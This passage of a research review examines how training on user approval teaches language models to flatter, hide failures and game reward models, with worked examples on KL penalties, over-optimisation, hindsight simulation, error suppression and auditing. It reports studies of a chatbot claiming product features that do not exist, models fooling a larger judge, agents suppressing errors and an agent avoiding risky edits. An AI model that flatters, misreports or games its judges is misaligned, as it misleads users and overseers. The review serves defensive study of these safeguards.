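Given the critique, the question-answering results are a poor guide to well-designed training, where the model and the judge both have the information they need. The results are still relevant to user feedback, because users often lack that information. A customer who can't see that a booking failed is in much the same position as a reward model that can't read the story. Williams and colleagues had cited the question-answering study as a conservative estimate of the risk with real users, reasoning that a model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator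 and so can't exploit individual weaknesses. Carroll, who co-led the experiments with simulated users, also co-wrote the critique. It accepts that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but disputes how strongly this appears in ordinary training with annotators.

### How people rate flattering answers

Rating studies suggest that mild flattery appeals to far more than a small minority of people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. None of the personal traits the researchers examined significantly changed the size of this effect.

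A 9% difference is small for any single answer, but it is systematic, so more ratings would not average it out. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the effect has a limit. A model may therefore become more flattering towards everyone up to a point, but develop the more extreme encouragement seen in the therapy experiment only towards the few users who reward it. These behaviours would require different checks, because a test on typical users could detect the flattery but not the extreme encouragement.

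Some users may also bias training on purpose by rating answers to encourage harmful behaviour, as Williams and colleagues note in the 2025 conference version of their paper. A thumbs-up looks the same in the log whatever the motive. If a product also stores information about its users, these ratings could teach a model to behave badly only with people who share the raters' profile.

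## Limiting optimisation and checking approval against outcomes

When users reward flattery or overlook failures, developers can limit how far training optimises for user approval, or they can check separately whether the outputs were good. Limiting optimisation reduces the damage from a wrong reward, but correcting the reward requires better information.

### What a KL penalty can hold back

A KL penalty charges a model for moving away from a reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the training objective as

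average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

The last term is the *KL divergence*. For each output of the trained model π, we take the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under the reference model π₀, and then average over π's outputs. The constant β sets the price of moving. If it were 0, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. With a positive β, the best policy is

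π*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *r* is the reward and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The reference model flatters the user 10% of the time and answers honestly the other 90%. Users approve 90% of the flattering answers and 60% of the honest ones. At β = 0.3, the flattering answer has a weight of 0.1 × e^(0.9/0.3) = 2.01 and the honest answer has a weight of 0.9 × e^(0.6/0.3) = 6.65. Flattery's share is therefore 2.01/8.66, or 23%.

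| β | Flattering answers | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 63% |
| 1 | 13% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 81% |

A stronger penalty makes the shift smaller, but flattery never falls below its original 10%. The penalty also limits improvements. If the rare answer were the better one, its share would rise only to 13% at β = 1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimisation increases agreement with a user's false belief on a given prompt exactly when exp(*r*/β) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Here *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. When β is small, the highest-rewarded answers dominate the average, so weakening the penalty can turn a decrease in agreement into an increase. Suppose honest answers receive a reward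 of 0.6, while half of the flattering ones receive 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Flattery has the lower average reward, and at β = 1 its share of answers falls slightly, from 10% to 9.8%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 53%. A trial run with a strong penalty could therefore miss sycophancy that would appear under a weaker one.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to stop agreement from rising. In the table's example, the penalty would be 0.3 at every β. This prevents the rise, but the training system has to detect that the user's belief is false, which it can't do from the user's approval.

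Results differ on how much the KL penalty helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training against an ordinary reward model worked much better with the penalty than without it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the penalty no better than stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results than the penalty by steering training towards regions where the reward model stays more accurate. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye at the wrong moments even though its training included a KL penalty.

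Because approval rates lie between 0 and 1, the penalty limits how much the odds between two answers can change to a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Reward models with unbounded scores have no such limit, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty can fail when their errors are occasionally extreme. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that does not repair the reward, which seems right.

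### When more training makes the model worse

*Over-optimisation* occurs when the measured reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. In the classic measurement of this effect, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters, who would have cost too much, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the larger model's choices between two answers at a time, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

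One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The true gain from this closely followed the formula

*d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain would be:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True gain |
|---|---|---|
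| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The proxy's score would rise with each row. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed a slightly different formula, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more training data raised the true score.

Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If normally distributed noise, unrelated to quality, made up a quarter of the variance in the proxy's scores, each extra point would still bring three-quarters of a point of real quality on average. A fall requires another kind of error. For example, the proxy may overrate a certain style, and the model may use that style more and more.

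Later work has confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO that train without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern persists across methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it, with diminishing returns.

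Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train three chat models. Most of the chat models eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the larger model collapsed. Bigger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak in the larger model's scores, but neither bigger judges nor any of the four KL penalties they tried prevented the collapse. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the chat models scored well with the larger model too, but only because they had learned to fool it as well.

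Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a rule for how far to optimise. In their theory, the best achievable true gain grows roughly with

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that training allows. The allowance should therefore grow with log *M*. A smaller one wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. More data helps very slowly, since going from one million comparisons to two million would raise the limit by only about 2.5%.

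The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gain fitted the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from an existing chat model, so the rule is still untested when a chat model is trained. It is also untested with human preferences.

All these studies measure the gap between a proxy and the judge it imitates. Closing that gap isn't enough. In Meta's heart experiment, hearts rose about as much as predicted, but helpfulness fell. Developers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't come from approval, even to decide when to stop training.

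### Asking again when the result is known

A user who rates an assistant just after being promised the perfect television is judging a prediction about the purchase. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to ask for the rating after the user learns how the purchase turned out. Collecting real outcomes would have been slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulated the outcomes, a method they call *hindsight simulation*.

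In the main test, a chatbot advises customers in an online shop about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, who asks questions and then buys one product or none. In ordinary training, the simulated customer compares two such conversations straight away. In hindsight training, the customer first learns whether the purchase meets the requirement.

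The researchers scored the true benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 was enough scored 0.8. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. With feedback given in hindsight, satisfaction and the true benefit both rose.

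Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
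| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most important for anyone who runs live tests. Immediate ratings were nearly the same for the two chatbots, and slightly higher for the one that misled people. The other rows show large differences, although the participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

Simulated outcomes can remove the incentive to mislead even if they are inaccurate. The simulator can run without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing a product dishonestly. But a simulator with a consistent error, such as overrating one brand's reliability, would still train the chatbot to recommend that brand.

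The second, hindsight rating in this design also couldn't show whether the chatbot had talked participants out of a suitable product, because those who bought nothing received no further information. The booking assistant trained on simulated users learned a similar way of avoiding bad ratings.

### Why a partial view rewards concealment

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models feedback from people who see only part of what happened. In the model, a person forms a belief about the rest from what they see, and rates what they believe happened. Training then favours the policy that looks best to that person.

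In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that installation fails half the time. A success is worth +1, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2, because nobody knows to fix it. When the log doesn't mention the software, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. The user therefore values that log at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

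| Behaviour | Average value to the user | Average value as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0 | 0 |
| Hides errors | −0.5 | +0.4 |

An agent no longer benefits from hiding errors if the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%. But a suspicious user may give an agent no credit for good work done quietly, so the agent can get more reward by producing long logs that the user would rather not read.

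Lang and colleagues call these behaviours *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. They prove that if the feedback favours a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these behaviours compared with a truly best policy that the feedback doesn't favour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence.

A training system could correct for the user's limited view if it knew what the user believed. This correction produced the best policy in three of four small simulated cases. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of ratings could show how much the user minded the suppression. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to estimate users' beliefs, which differ from one user to the next.

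### Outcomes that come late or never

Waiting for real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but it slows training. By the time an outcome is known, unrelated events may have influenced it, or the model may have been updated.

Missing outcomes are harder to deal with than late ones. Suppose a company learns the outcome of 60% of its agent's tasks, and 10% of those failed. The known failures are 6% of all tasks, so the true failure rate is somewhere between 6%, if all the other tasks succeeded, and 46%, if they all failed. Running more tasks won't narrow this range unless the company finds out more about the missing outcomes.

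Some outcomes may never become visible. For example, someone who drops a good business idea on a chatbot's advice won't find out that it would have succeeded. In such cases, waiting for the outcome doesn't help, and someone other than the user has to judge the chatbot's answer.

### Auditing approved outputs

Lang and colleagues suggest combining easy-to-collect ratings based on a partial view with harder-to-collect ones based on a full view. An audit does this by checking a random sample of approved outputs against information the user didn't have. For example, the auditor can run additional tests on code or look up a booking in the database.

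Suppose users approved 50,000 outputs in a week, and an audit of 400 of them finds 48 failures. The estimated failure rate is 12%, with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/400), or 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 15%. That means roughly 6,000 approved failures, probably between 4,400 and 7,600. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of outputs, so a large product doesn't need a much larger audit.

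The audited sample has to be random, because auditing only the outputs that led to complaints would miss failures that users didn't notice. Even if 300 audits find no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch 80% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, a measured failure rate of 12% corresponds to a true failure rate of (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. Developers can estimate these error rates by having experts recheck some of the audits.

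If a chatbot behaves badly only with 2% of users, a random audit of 400 outputs will include about eight from conversations with them, too few to measure the problem well. The company could instead audit 200 outputs from that group and 200 from everyone else, then weight the results by the groups' real sizes. This works only if the auditors know which group to separate, and they may not, because in the experiments with simulated users even a favourite colour could become the cue for bad behaviour.

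Developers can also use audit results in training, but the penalty for a false claim has to be large enough to deter it. Suppose a false claim of success earns +1 when nobody checks it, and admitting failure earns 0. If auditors check 5% of claims and always catch the false ones, the penalty has to be greater than 19 before lying earns less than honesty on average, since at 19 the expected gain (0.95 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 19). Such large, rare penalties make training noisy. A model might also learn to fool the auditors, so developers should keep a separate set of checks that never affects the reward.

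### Release decisions that approval cannot settle

With audits, a company can overrule a favourable *A/B test*, a live comparison in which it randomly assigns users to different versions. For example, a new version might raise approval from 60% to 66%, while audits find that failures have risen from 10% to 20% of approved outputs.

| Per 100 outputs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 66 |
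| Approved and good | 54 | 53 |
| Approved failures | 6 | 13 |

The new version wins the A/B test, but users approve slightly fewer good outputs and overlook more than twice as many failures. With 400 audits of each version, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in failures. Auditing some rejected outputs would show whether users also reject more good outputs from the new version.

A company should set its limits before it sees the results. Otherwise it will probably give more weight to a precise approval figure from millions of users than to an audit of a few hundred outputs. If the limit were 15% failures, the earlier audit would be a borderline case and a reason to check more outputs before release. OpenAI's promise to let behavioural problems block a launch is a step in this direction, but such a promise is easier to enforce when it includes a numerical limit.

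To catch an agent that avoids risky edits, as Composer did, developers need to count refusals, questions and edits separately, each as a share of all requests. They also need to separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, because the total could stay constant while a model starts refusing harmless requests and accepting harmful ones. These counts show that behaviour has changed, but someone still has to read examples to judge whether the change is good.

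### Which safeguards researchers have tested

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking a trained model with fresh human judgments, hostile prompts and safety tests. This is sensible, but there is much less evidence about how well these checks work on models trained from user feedback than about the KL penalty.

| Safeguard | Evidence | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Several experiments, with mixed results | A reward that favours the wrong answer |
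| More preference data | Experiments with AI judges | Biases that users share |
| Simulated hindsight | Simulations and a study of 200 people | Outcomes the simulator gets wrong or leaves out |
| Modelling what users believe | Four small simulated cases | Events that look identical to the user |
| Audits of approved outputs | Recommended on statistical grounds | Failures the auditors can't recognise |
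| Separate counts of behaviour | Cursor's account of one product | Harm that leaves the counts unchanged |
| Release limits that can overrule approval | Recommended after failures such as GPT-4o's | Problems nobody measures |
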